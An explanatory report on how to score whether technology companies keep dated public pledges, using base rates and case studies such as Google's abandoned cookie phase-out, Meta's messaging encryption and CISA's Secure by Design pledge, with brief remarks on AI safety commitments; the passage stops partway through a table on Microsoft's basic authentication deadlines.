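# How often technology companies keep dated public pledges, and what this implies for AI safety commitments

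## What a dated pledge is and how to score its outcome

A dated pledge is a company's public promise to do something specific by a stated date. Technology companies make such promises about privacy, security and online content, and AI companies now make them about safety, such as promising to publish a policy or finish a security upgrade by a given month. Users, business partners and governments plan around these promises, so it matters how often companies keep them. Measuring this requires first defining "pledge" and "kept", because neither has an obvious meaning.

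In January 2020, Google announced in the Chromium Blog's *Building a more private web* (2020) that its Chrome browser would phase out third-party cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people from site to site. Google wrote, "Our intention is to do this within two years." Scoring this case requires deciding whether a stated intention counts as a pledge.

Political scientists who count election promises faced the same problem, and their solution also works well here. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), in *The Fulfillment of Parties’ Election Pledges*, counted a statement as a pledge, however firmly it was worded, if someone could later gather evidence and argue that the promised thing had or had not happened. A sentence beginning "we support" could qualify, but "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families" could not, because no evidence would ever settle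 it. By that standard, Google's intention is a pledge, while a company's statement that it wants to be the most trusted platform by 2025 is an aspiration, even though it includes a date. Some statements are borderline. The AI company Anthropic (2026), for example, sets target dates for safety goals that it says are "subject to change". These are testable, so it seems reasonable to score them and record the disclaimer alongside.

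A product forecast is harder to distinguish from a pledge, since it is often testable. US securities law calls such forecasts "forward-looking statements", a category that the U.S. Code defines to include management's plans and objectives for future operations. A company that tells investors it expects to ship a headset in the autumn is making a prediction about its own business. A pledge offers something to other people, such as fewer trackers or a published test result, and they usually can't make the company deliver. Many announcements do both, and the best a scorer can do is classify the doubtful cases before looking at their outcomes.

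Somebody outside the company can punish it for failing to meet a legal duty. Voluntary pledges sometimes become legal duties later. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers the policies in which large AI developers describe how they handle catastrophic risk. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its own policy. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes, but the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If the threat of a penalty makes companies more punctual, counting legal duties together with voluntary pledges would make companies seem to keep their voluntary pledges on time more often than they do.

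A pledge that anyone can score has five parts: who promises, what they will do, by when, under what conditions, and what evidence would show that they had done it. Google's announcement supplied the first four, but Google would remove the cookies only once the replacements met the needs of users, publishers and advertisers, and it would judge for itself when that was. The announcement named no evidence. That matters little for a browser, because outsiders can check what it does, but it matters a great deal for promises about what happens inside a company. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) recommends that companies report on each commitment six months after making it.

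A dated pledge with a condition attached also differs from a conditional pledge, which has no date and falls due only when some event occurs, such as an AI model reaching a dangerous capability. A conditional pledge therefore cannot be scored by checking whether the company acted by a set date.

### Four outcomes and the rules for assigning them

Once a dated pledge has run its course, it has ended in one of four ways:

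- *Kept on time*: the company delivered everything it promised by the first date it announced.
- *Kept late*: the company delivered everything, but after that date.
- *Narrowed*: the company reduced the promise in scope, strength or coverage, before or at delivery.
- *Dropped*: the company withdrew the promise or let it lapse without delivering.

A pledge is scored against the first date the company announced, even if the company later revises it. Otherwise a company could build a perfect record by postponing each deadline just before it arrived. The rule is hard on a company that finds a flaw in testing and sensibly waits, and harder on one that announces early than on one that says nothing until the work is nearly done. Good reasons for a delay belong in the account of why it happened, but they don't change the score, because the delay affected anyone who had planned around the first date,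 whatever the reason.

If a company delivers late and also delivers less than it pledged, the outcome is "narrowed", with the delay noted, because "kept late" applies only when the company delivers everything it pledged. If the company is still working on the pledge after the date has passed, it has missed the date, but the pledge has no final outcome yet. If a company delivers and later withdraws what it delivered, the original score stands and the reversal gets a separate entry. This keeps the score of a kept pledge from staying provisional, while still recording a real loss to the people who were relying on what the company delivered.

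An invented example shows how much a pledge's score can depend on these choices. In March 2021 a photo-sharing company, Fernlight, promises to let users erase their location history with one button, on both its phone app and its website, by 31 December 2022. In November 2022 it moves the date to 30 June 2023. It adds the button to the phone app on 16 June 2023 and says nothing about the website. It adds the button to the website at the end of February 2024. In October 2025 a redesign removes both buttons.

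| How the scorer proceeds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Uses the revised date and accepts the phone version | Kept, two weeks early |
| Uses the first date and accepts the phone version | Kept five and a half months late |
| Uses the first date, requires both versions, scores in December 2023 | Narrowed |
| Uses the first date, requires both versions, scores in December 2024 | Kept fourteen months late |
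| Looks for the button in December 2025 | Broken |

The answers in the table are all based on correct facts, but under the rules above the pledge scores as "kept late", by fourteen months, with a reversal recorded in October 2025. The two middle rows show why scorers should also record the date of scoring, since a pledge can look narrowed for a while and then recover.

Real counts vary in the same way. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 firms that had set targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. It found that 633 met their target, 88 failed, and the other 320 "disappeared", meaning they never disclosed the outcome. The share of firms that kept their word is 88% if the disappeared firms are left out and 61% if they are counted as failures. Neither treatment is quite right, because some firms had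 replaced the old target with a more ambitious one, while others seem to have quietly dropped a target they were going to miss. For disappeared firms whose targets were absolute amounts, the researchers could work out the result from the firms' own emissions data, and 63% would have missed. If that share held for all 320, which is a guess, the overall success rate would be about 72%.

Partial delivery also complicates scoring. Thomson and colleagues found that parties in government fulfilled 59% of their election pledges "at least partially", a figure that combines partly and fully kept pledges.

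Any set of rules leaves some judgement to the scorer, but deciding whether a pledge was kept takes less of it than one might expect. When Thomson and colleagues had nine researchers mark the pledges in one Canadian manifesto, pairs of them agreed on average 74% of the time. When seven researchers judged whether 40 pledges had been fully, partially or not fulfilled, average agreement was 93%. Agreement was somewhat easier in the second test because all seven worked from evidence that a country specialist had already collected. Still, the difference suggests that a biased scorer could distort the results most when deciding what counts as a pledge.

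### Base rates and the outside view

Outcomes scored by the same rules can be added up to calculate a base rate, which is the share of similar past cases that ended a given way. The set of cases judged similar enough to include is called a reference class. People mostly don't use base rates as the starting point for their forecasts, even when they know the numbers.

The standard illustration comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making in Israel. After about a year he asked each member to estimate privately how long the rest would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox, whose own estimate had been as optimistic as the others', realised that about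 40% of those teams had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. He rated the present team slightly below average. The group carried on and completed the book eight years later, but nobody ever used it.

The two-year estimates came from what Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky called the inside view, meaning they were based on the team's own plan and its progress so far. Fox's second answer came from the outside view, which means setting aside the details of the case and looking at how similar cases usually end. Kahneman says the outside view's accuracy on this occasion was a fluke and proves nothing, so the case for using it has to rest on more general grounds.

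*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) gives one reason planners underestimate delays. A building goes up on time only if nothing delays it, such as a late delivery, a strike or bad weather. Each mishap is unlikely, so a planner who considers them one at a time dismisses them all, even though the chance that at least one occurs can be large. With ten independent hazards of 5% each, that chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The outside view avoids this error by predicting from the record of past projects, which already includes the effects of mishaps, even those nobody would have thought to list.

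They did not propose throwing away what a forecaster knows about the particular case. Their procedure starts from the average of the reference class and moves toward the forecaster's hunch, but only as far as hunches of that kind have earned:

forecast = class average + ρ × (hunch − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and actual results, which is 0 if the predictions are useless and 1 if they are perfect. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. The editor thinks he could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, which converts to a ρ of roughly 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. Kahneman and Tversky added that nobody had yet evaluated these procedures systematically.

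The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, described the first practical use of the method, which he called reference class forecasting. It has three steps: choose a class of comparable past projects, establish the spread of their outcomes, and place the new project within that spread. For the UK Department for Transport, he and the consultancy Cowi assembled classes of completed projects, including one of 172 road projects. Four-fifths of the road projects had overrun their budgets by 32% or less. A planner with a road estimated at £100 million should therefore budget £132 million to keep the risk of overspending to one in five, or £115 million if a 50% risk is acceptable. Planners could add less only if they had evidence that they estimated costs better than their predecessors.

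For company pledges, the spread consists of the share that ended in each of the four outcomes and the length of the delays. The weak point is the choice of class. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes this choice as involving "both art and science" and finding cases with valid data as the hardest part of the work. A single company's past pledges are a natural class but usually a very small one, while pooling the pledges of all technology companies gives a large class that groups a changed browser setting with the rebuilding of a messaging system. The type of promise also matters. In the election data, parties fulfilled 89% of their pledges to leave something as it was, compared with 59% of pledges overall, so a class with many such pledges would look misleadingly reliable.

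Flyvbjerg concedes that choosing a reference class is harder for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss outcomes with no precedent. Kahneman and Tversky suggest partly addressing the first problem by forecasting a different quantity. Even if development costs in two industries can't be compared, the percentages by which they ran over budget can be. Likewise, a cookie ban and a safety test have little in common technically, but both can be scored on whether they arrived by the promised date.

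### Why famous failures cannot supply a base rate

The few broken promises that people remember from technology news aren't enough to show how often companies break their pledges. Calculating that base rate requires dividing the number of broken pledges by the total number of pledges, and a list of failures is missing the total as well as some of the broken pledges.

Suppose companies make 100 pledges and break 20. If reporters remember half of the broken pledges and one in twenty of the kept ones, their list will have ten failures and four successes. Someone working from that list would estimate a failure rate of 71%, although the true rate is 20%. In general, if *f* is the true failure rate, *a* the chance that a failure makes the list and *b* the chance that a success does, the share of failures on the list is *fa* / (*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*). When *b* is zero, the list contains only failures,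 whatever the value of *f*.

In 1994 the Standish Group, a consultancy, reported an average cost overrun of 189% among software projects that had run into difficulty, and government reports and researchers repeated the number for years. Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, compared it with three other surveys from 1984 to 1992, which had found averages of 33% or 34%. Those surveys included successful projects, which Standish's average left out, but successes made up only 16% of Standish's sample, too few to explain the gap. A more likely cause is that Standish, by its own description, asked executives to "share failure stories". Jørgensen and Moløkken could not prove that this explained the gap, because Standish would not disclose how it chose its projects. Standish collected 365 responses, more than any of the other surveys, but a larger sample would not correct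 such a bias. The inflated figure also did harm, because a project with a 146% overrun was defended as better than the industry average.

Even with better sampling, Moløkken and Jørgensen found in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* that 60 to 80% of projects overran on effort or schedule, though the typical overrun was much smaller than alarming accounts had implied.

It is unsafe to lower an estimate of the failure rate on the assumption that the news exaggerates failure, because the news can also understate it. In the case of the emissions targets, the media reported on 48 of the 633 firms that met their targets and only 3 of the 88 that failed. An estimate based on that coverage would put the failure rate at about 6%, half the true rate among firms that disclosed a result. All three firms whose failures made the news had admitted them in their own reports.

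The solution is to choose the group before looking at the results, for example every signatory of one agreement, or every firm with a target for one year. Such a group is called a cohort. It includes both the dull successes and the promises that nobody mentions again. Jiang and colleagues could see the 320 disappeared targets only because they started from the firms' earlier filings. If they had started from press releases about the targets' outcomes, they would have found twelve firms, all of them successful.

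## Privacy pledges: tracking cookies and encrypted messages

Google's promise to remove tracking cookies from Chrome and Meta's promise to encrypt private messages are among the best-known privacy pledges of the past decade. Because they are famous, they can't show how often companies keep such pledges. They are still worth studying because both companies publicly explained their changes of plan. In Google's case, a regulator and outside researchers also gathered evidence that can be used to check its explanations.

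### Google's plan for Chrome

A cookie is a short string of letters and numbers that a website sends to a browser, which stores it and sends it back on the next visit. A third-party cookie comes from a domain other than the one the person is visiting, typically because the page includes an image, a social media button or an ad that the browser fetches from elsewhere (UK Competition and Markets Authority [CMA], 2025). If one advertising company has ads on a news site, a shoe shop and a health forum, it can set a cookie at the first and recognise the same browser at the other two. It can then show people ads for the shoes they looked at last week and tell the shop whether its ads led to sales.

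Some other browsers were already blocking these cookies when Google announced its plan in January 2020. Google argued on the Chromium Blog that blocking undermined websites that depend on advertising and encouraged fingerprinting, which identifies a device by its combination of settings. People can do little to stop fingerprinting, whereas they can delete cookies. Google therefore wanted to build replacements, in a project called the Privacy Sandbox, and remove the cookies once the replacements worked.

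The replacements moved much of ad targeting into the browser. Each week, Chrome's Topics tool picked the five subjects from a list of 469 that best matched a person's browsing, and it gave advertisers up to three subjects drawn from the past three weeks (CMA, 2024). An advertiser could learn that someone liked football without learning which sites they had read. *The Rise and Fall of Google’s Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes two other important tools. Protected Audience ran auctions inside the browser for ads about sites the person had previously visited, and Attribution Reporting gave advertisers deliberately imprecise reports of the resulting sales. Websites and advertising firms would have to rebuild their systems around these tools, so Google could not meet the conditions of its pledge alone.

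### How the date moved

Google's two-year deadline was January 2022. Seven months before it, *An updated timeline for Privacy Sandbox milestones* (Goel, 2021) set a new schedule, under which Chrome would remove the cookies over three months and finish in late 2023. Vinay Goel, the product director responsible, wrote that publishers and advertising companies needed time to move their services, and he made the schedule subject to talks with the CMA. The tools were not ready. Chrome and others had made more than 30 proposals, and four were in public trials. One that Google had tried out, FLoC, sorted people into groups with similar browsing habits. Google dropped it at the start of 2022, after digital rights campaigners had warned that it would worsen discrimination and predatory targeting (Fortune, 2024), and replaced it with Topics.

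Google announced a second delay in mid-2022, writing in *Expanding testing for the Privacy Sandbox for the Web* that the most consistent feedback it had received was a need for more time to test. It now intended to begin removing the cookies in the second half of 2024. The closest it came to keeping the pledge was in January 2024, when it switched the cookies off for a random 1% of Chrome users, about 30 million people according to Silicon UK's *Google Delays Removal Of Third-Party Cookies, Again*.

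On 23 April 2024, Google postponed the removal of third-party cookies a third time, to early 2025. Its *Update on the plan for phase-out of third-party cookies on Chrome* (2024) gave two reasons: industry, regulators and developers wanted different things, and the CMA needed time to study test results due at the end of June. The new date depended on Google and the CMA reaching an agreement.

Google's first two target dates, 2022 and 2023, were for finishing the removal of tracking cookies, but its last two, 2024 and 2025, were for starting it. People usually summarise this history as a slip from each date to the next, which slightly understates the delay.

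Google then changed the promise itself when Anthony Chavez, the vice president in charge of the project, announced on 22 July 2024 that Chrome would keep third-party cookies and instead ask people to make a choice that applied to all their browsing. In *A new path for Privacy Sandbox on the web* (Chavez, 2024), he wrote that early tests of the replacements were promising, but that the transition required a lot of work from many companies and would affect everyone in online advertising. He gave no date for the new prompt.

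Google never introduced the prompt either. In *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome*, published on 22 April 2025, Chavez (2025) wrote that Chrome would keep its existing arrangement, in which people can block the cookies in the settings. He cited continuing disagreement in the industry and several changes since 2019: faster adoption of privacy technology, new security uses of AI and a changed regulatory environment. These are reasons to think removing the cookies is less necessary or harder to agree on, but they don't explain why Google could not show users the prompt.

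Six months later, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) announced that Google was retiring ten of the project's technologies, including Topics, Protected Audience and Attribution Reporting, citing low adoption and what companies had told Google about their value. Google kept a few, including one that confines a third party's cookie to the site where it was set. One of the ten, IP Protection, had been a small dated pledge itself. It was meant to hide people's internet addresses from trackers in Chrome's Incognito mode, and in April Google had planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2025. Google cancelled it on 17 October, 17 days after the quarter ended.

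Both pledges count as dropped. In August 2024, a scorer could reasonably have counted the cookie pledge as narrowed, since a prompt would have led some people to turn the cookies off, but that version lasted nine months. Google then withdrew the plan instead of continuing to wait for its conditions to be met, so the pledge counts as dropped even if it never fell due. Google had promised to act only once the replacements met the needs of users, publishers and advertisers, and their failure to do so is a fair point in its defense when assigning blame.

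### What the UK regulator made Google promise

The CMA opened an investigation in January 2021, a year after the pledge. It suspected that removing the cookies could abuse Google's dominant position in browsers. Google's advertising competitors relied on third-party cookies to recognise people across the web. Losing them would hurt competitors more than Google, which could still learn a great deal about users from its own services, such as Search and YouTube. Competitors would also depend on replacement tools that Google had designed and could alter. The CMA noted in 2024 that Google's ad-serving system handled more than 90% of the display ads served in the UK.

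The CMA was concerned about Google's announcement as well as its plan. It said Google's statements had led people to expect that the company would remove the cookies within two years, but had left the industry unsure what would replace them. It also said the statements themselves were likely to amount to an abuse. A company can therefore get into legal trouble for a dated pledge before it has kept or broken it.

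Google offered commitments to settle the matter, and the CMA accepted them on 11 February 2022. They were legally binding and governed how Google would remove the cookies, but did not oblige it to remove any. Google had to consult other companies and involve the CMA and the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), in the design. It could not favour its own advertising business, and it accepted limits on the data that business could use after the removal. Before removing the cookies, it had to wait at least 60 days, which could be extended to 120, while the CMA considered any remaining concerns. According to the log in the CMA's *Investigation into Google’s ‘Privacy Sandbox’ browser changes*, ING Bank acted as monitoring trustee for the rules on data and favouritism, and a specialist firm helped it examine data flows. By accepting the commitments, the CMA closed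 the investigation without finding that Google had broken the law.

Google seems to have kept these commitments. The CMA judged it compliant in the first quarter of 2024 and wrote in January 2025 that the trustee had not reported any breach. The commitments ended because Google dropped the voluntary pledge. Two weeks after abandoning the prompt, Google asked the CMA to release it. All fifteen organisations that responded to the consultation objected, and several argued that Google could change its mind again once monitoring ended. The CMA replied that its concerns had depended on Google's plan to remove the cookies, that Google had told it in writing that it no longer had such a plan, and that it could open a new case if that changed. It released Google on 17 October 2025, the day Google retired the tools.

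### Why the cookies stayed

The regulator accounts for part of the delay. Google's 2021 schedule already depended on the CMA, and the CMA's April 2024 report said the two had agreed on a "limited delay" to resolve outstanding issues and study the test results. But the CMA never forbade Google from removing the cookies. The same report said that its concerns did not rule out the changes, and it left Google to decide when to start the standstill. Google could have started one over the CMA's objections, though it would have risked another investigation.

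Not every regulator wanted the cookies to stay. The Law Society of Ireland's *Google's Chrome shift disappoints regulators* (2024) reported that the ICO said it was disappointed when Google announced its reversal in July 2024. The CMA is more closely connected to Google's later decision to drop the prompt. It held that a prompt was still a way of withdrawing cookies from rivals, so the commitments would have to change to cover it, and it was still discussing those changes with Google in February 2025. Google dropped the prompt two months later and no longer needed new commitments. The timing is consistent with Google deciding that the prompt did not justify further negotiation, although Google did not say so.

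Google said it retired the tools because of weak adoption, and few companies did use them. Garrett Johnson, a marketing professor at Boston University, has tracked their use across 59,000 websites. He and his colleagues found "anemic" adoption even before Google reversed course, according to the trade publication AdExchanger. Grib and colleagues used a crawler to check the 10,000 most popular websites for the tools every week from June 2025 to January 2026. After accepting a site's privacy terms, the crawler found Protected Audience on about 8% of sites at the start and almost none by the end. Google had approved 265 organisations to use the restricted tools, but only 50 did so in the first week and 41 in the last.

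Grib and colleagues conclude that the market began abandoning the tools well before Google retired them. The decline did begin before the October announcement, but their first measurement came two months after Google had confirmed that the cookies would stay, when nobody had much reason to use a substitute. Johnson's earlier data is better evidence that low adoption came first. But a company deciding whether to spend money on the new tools in 2023 had to guess whether Google would really remove the cookies, and Google had already postponed twice. The missed dates therefore probably caused some of the weak adoption.

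In a 2024 survey by the research firm Forrester, 61% of marketers at companies that sell to consumers did not believe Google would remove third-party cookies, and 69% had concerns about whether the Privacy Sandbox was a viable replacement. Forrester published the figures in *Google Finally Scraps Its Cookie Deprecation Plans* on the day of the reversal. The 61% is the share of marketers who doubted the pledge, not the probability that it would fail. The majority was right, and could have reached that view from Google's record of delays alone. Digiday's *Google delays third-party cookie demise yet again* reported a much smaller survey of 46 marketers in April 2024, in which 39% expected the removal in the second quarter of 2025 or later, so some people still doubted the date more than the promise.

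Google's income also matters, because most of it comes from advertising. The best evidence of how removing cookies would affect it comes from an experiment that the CMA and Google set up in the first half of 2024. Chrome randomly assigned browsers to three groups: one kept its cookies, a second lost them but had the replacement tools, and a smaller third had neither. Advertising companies, including Google, then compared results across the groups. The CMA's *Testing of Google’s Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) reports that publishers earned around 30% less for each ad shown without cookies, even when the tools were available. Advertisers' spending fell by 14% on DV360, Google's ad-buying platform, and by 11% on Google Ads. Without the tools, the falls would have been about ten percentage points larger.

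Google's own sites would have been affected less. The CMA estimated that Search would likely lose between 0 and 10% of its revenue and YouTube between 10 and 20%, because ads would become harder to measure. It published only these ranges. The real effects might have been milder, since few companies took part in the test and the tools were still improving.

These figures suggest Google had a motive for keeping the cookies, but it might also have gained from removing them. Many rivals depended on third-party cookies more than Search did, so removing them might have pushed advertisers towards Google, which was the CMA's original concern. In Google's test, its platform for publishers showed about 9% more ads on traffic without cookies. The CMA put little weight on that result because few rivals were using the tools at the time. It is hard to say from outside whether Google stood to gain or lose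 overall.

Google's income and the quality of the tools are also difficult to separate as causes of the failure. Google promised to remove the cookies only when advertisers and publishers no longer needed them, and it earns its money by selling ads for those same companies. If the tools had worked as well as cookies, the removal would have cost Google little, and the CMA would have had less to object to. They did not work as well, and that seems to me the most likely underlying cause. The CMA's unresolved concerns then made it legally risky to remove the cookies anyway, and the delays gave everyone else a reason not to help.

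### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple kept a comparable promise, but about seven months late. In June 2020 it announced that apps on its devices would have to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The rule was due with iOS 14, a version of the iPhone's software that Apple released that September. Shortly before the release, Apple postponed the rule to early 2021, saying developers needed time to prepare. It took effect with iOS 14.5 on 26 April 2021. Because Apple delivered the whole requirement, the pledge is scored as kept late.

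Apple had an easier job than Google. It did not offer advertisers a substitute that worked as well as tracking, and it could enforce its rule through its own App Store. Most of the cost fell on other companies. Meta told investors in February 2022 that it expected Apple's change to reduce Meta's revenue that year by about $10 billion.

Apple also had trouble with competition regulators, but at a different stage. The French authority declined to suspend the prompt in March 2021, before it launched. In March 2025, when the prompt had been on people's phones for almost four years, the authority fined Apple €150 million for the way the company had put the rule into practice.

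### Meta's promise of encrypted messages

In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, published an essay called *A Privacy-Focused Vision for Social Networking*. He promised that over the next few years the company would rebuild more of its services around private messaging with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. The company's WhatsApp already worked this way. Messenger users could turn encryption on for a particular chat, but few services of Messenger's size had ever made it the default.

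"The next few years" is too vague to score. Facebook first named a year in April 2021, when it said that Messenger and Instagram would not be fully encrypted until 2022 at the earliest. This set only an earliest date, so the company could have delivered in 2030 without contradicting it. In November 2021 Antigone Davis, the company's head of safety, wrote in the *Telegraph* that it did not plan to finish making encryption the default on all its messaging services until sometime in 2023. Most people took this as a delay of a year. Davis's statement is easier to score because it specifies both what the company would finish and when.

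She said the company was taking its time to get the change right, and the main difficulty was child safety. A company that can't read messages can't scan them for images of child abuse. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that Messenger had accounted for nearly 12 million of the 18.4 million reports of such material worldwide in 2018. In October 2019, ministers from the US, the UK and Australia asked Facebook not to go ahead without protecting public safety and giving investigators access to messages.

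Senior Meta employees also warned in 2019 that encryption would leave the company unable to detect and report much of the abuse it was then finding, according to internal documents that became public in early 2026 through New Mexico's child-safety lawsuit against Meta. Meta responded that it had spent the following years building protections that don't depend on reading messages, such as limits on which adults can contact teenagers. Whether those protections made up for the lost reports is a separate question from whether Meta kept its pledge, but the warnings make it hard to treat the delay as mere stalling.

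On 6 December 2023 Meta began making encryption the default for personal chats and calls on Messenger, and said the change would take months to reach everyone. The default did not cover group chats. On Instagram, people still had to turn encryption on for each chat, and Meta offered it only in some places. In March 2026 the company announced that it would remove the Instagram option, which ended on 8 May 2026.

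Meta's explanation was that very few people used encrypted chats on Instagram, and that anyone who wanted them could use WhatsApp. Critics replied that few people used the option because Meta had hidden it in the settings of individual conversations. Both can be true, since people seldom change a default, whatever they think of privacy. But low use is a weak reason for abandoning the original promise. Meta had promised encryption by default, and few people turning it on themselves is poor evidence that few would have valued that. The child-safety warnings are another possible motive, although the same warnings applied to Messenger, where Meta kept encryption on.

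If Meta's pledge is counted as a single pledge covering all its messaging services, it scores as narrowed, with a reversal recorded in May 2026 for Instagram's encryption option. If each service is counted separately, one-to-one chats on Messenger would count as kept some months late, because the rollout had only begun when 2023 ended, and default encryption on Instagram would count as dropped. Anyone adding these cases to a larger tally has to choose a method beforehand, because the first gives Meta no kept pledges and the second gives it one.

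### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021, Apple announced a system to detect child abuse images without giving the company a general view of people's photos, and said it would arrive in the US later that year. The system would run on the iPhone and check photos being uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage service. The phone would convert each photo into a numerical code and compare it with the codes of known abuse images. Apple could examine the matching photos only after an account had passed a threshold of around 30 matches, and its staff would review them before making a report. Apple later dropped the plan, a decision many privacy advocates welcomed.

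More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to abandon the plan, fearing that governments would make the company search for other material once the scanning system existed. In September 2021 Apple said it would take more time to collect opinions and make improvements. In December 2022 it told *Wired* that it would not go ahead, and that companies could protect children without combing through personal data. Apple explained its decision more fully in a 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group. It raised much the same objections that critics had raised two years earlier, warning that scanning privately stored data could create new openings for thieves and lead to demands for wider surveillance.

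Apple's August 2021 announcement also included a tool to warn children about nude images in the Messages app. Apple released it in December 2021, within the promised year, but left out a feature that would have notified the parents of children under 13. Critics had warned that these notices could put some children in danger at home. The photo scanning therefore counts as dropped and the Messages tool as narrowed, though there is a reasonable argument that Apple was right to change its mind in both cases.

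On the day it confirmed the end of photo scanning, Apple announced that it would offer end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos and backups. It promised the feature to US users by the end of 2022 and said the rollout elsewhere would start in early 2023. Apple met both dates, making this the only pledge here that counts as kept on time, though it helped that the work was nearly finished when Apple announced it. In February 2025, however, Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in the UK, after the British government had reportedly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data.

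### Encryption promises that are still open

In January 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, started a campaign called "Encrypt It Already", which asked six companies to deliver encryption features they had announced, turn existing ones on by default, or build new ones (EFF, 2026). Help Net Security's *EFF calls out major tech companies on encryption promises* describes three groups of three demands. The first group, "Keep your promises", covers features that companies had said they were working on but had not released, such as encryption for group messages on Facebook. Android Authority's *The EFF is publicly shaming tech companies for dragging their feet* (2026) also lists secure texting between iPhones and Android phones, and private messages on the social network Bluesky.

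A list of unkept promises can't supply a base rate, and most of the promises on this list can't be scored as late. When Bluesky introduced direct messages in 2024, it said it hoped to encrypt them eventually, and Apple said in March 2025 that encrypted texting with Android phones would come in future software updates. Neither company gave a date. Davis's 2023 date did cover Facebook's group messages, because it applied to all of Meta's messaging services, so that part of Meta's pledge was more than two years overdue when the campaign began.

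All three features were still unreleased at that point. The texting feature progressed first, when Apple began testing it in a trial version of the iPhone's software in February 2026. It works only if Apple, Google and the phone networks that carry the messages all support the same encryption standard, so neither Apple nor Google can deliver it alone.

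## Security pledges and deadlines enforced by outsiders

Google, Meta and Apple set the dates of their privacy pledges themselves, so they could also move them. Most security promises work the same way, but software companies also face a security deadline they can't move. When Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, finds a flaw in a product, it gives the maker 90 days to release a fix, then publishes the details whether or not the flaw is fixed. How well companies meet that deadline gives some idea of how much it matters who controls the date.

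### CISA's Secure by Design pledge

On 8 May 2024, 68 software companies, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Microsoft, signed a voluntary pledge written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA gave each company one year from signing to show progress on seven goals:

- getting more customers to use multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in
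- reducing default passwords, which are the same on every copy of a product
- reducing at least one whole class of security flaw
- getting more customers to install security patches
- publishing a policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws without fear of being sued
- publishing fuller and faster entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws
- making it easier for customers to find evidence of a break-in.

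Most of these goals are nearly impossible to score. A company could choose which products to work on and how to measure its progress, and CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* accepted a blog post as evidence of that progress. Signatories promised only a "good-faith effort". CISA encouraged but did not require those that made no progress to explain why, so a company that published nothing may have failed or may just not have reported its work. The reporting policy is the clearest exception, because CISA specified what it must contain and anyone can look for it on a company's website. Outsiders can also check the CVE entries, at least for missing fields.

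CISA wanted firmer commitments, but industry executives objected, according to TechCentral.ie's *CISA’s Secure by Design initiative in limbo after key leaders resign* (2025). The final version was therefore easier for signatories to keep, though this does not count as narrowing because the companies had not yet promised anything.

By the six-month mark, 248 companies had signed the pledge. Jack Cable, who helped run the programme, said in The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that "maybe 15 or so" reports showed concrete, measurable progress. He said CISA was unlikely to remove companies that did nothing, because the public should be able to see who had followed through. Keeping those companies on the list also makes it easier to calculate how often signatories keep the pledge.

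Some companies made substantial progress. AWS said nearly 700,000 customers had started using multi-factor authentication since April 2024, and Microsoft began requiring it for several cloud services that October. Okta, which sells login software, had met three of the seven goals and said it was on track for the rest. But The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge* shows how little some companies had to change. The security company Fortinet had met many of the goals before it signed. AWS said it was already "well aligned" with them, and its customer count starts a month before the pledge existed. Goals that a company had already met count as kept, but they are not evidence that the pledge changed anything.

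The first 68 companies reached their one-year deadline on 8 May 2025. Around that time, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* page linked to reports from about ten companies. Roughly half of those were from the original group, so fewer than one in ten of the 68 had a report listed. Okta and the security company Sophos had both described their progress to The Record, but neither was on the page. The list was therefore incomplete and can't be used to count how many signatories kept their pledge.

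Cable had said that CISA wanted a civil-society organisation to judge the companies' progress independently. He left government in January 2025, and the two officials who led the programme announced their resignations less than three weeks before the first deadline. Companies kept signing. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* at one point listed 267 companies, and the security firm Bright Defense, in *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), put the total at 367 by July 2026. Bright Defense also reported Sophos's July 2025 statement that it had not fully achieved every goal. That statement is consistent with keeping the pledge, because Sophos had promised only to make progress.

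### Microsoft's retirement of basic authentication

Basic authentication is an old way for email programs to log in to a server. The program sends the username and password with every request and often stores them on the device, which makes them easier to steal. Microsoft announced in September 2019 that it would remove the method from Exchange Online, its email service for organisations (*Exchange Online deprecating Basic Authentication (Basic Auth)*, 2019). The original removal date was October 2020, according to ITPro's *Microsoft to scrap Basic Authentication in Exchange Online*.

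Microsoft then moved the date four times:

| When Microsoft announced the change | New plan |
|---|---|
| April 2020 | Switch-off in the second half of 2021 for customers still using it |
| February 2021 | No date for connections in use, while Microsoft switches off unused ones |
| September 2021 | Switch-off begins on 1 October 2022, whether or not customers still use it |
| September 2022 | Customers who ask can keep it for three more months, until a permanent switch-off in January 2023 |

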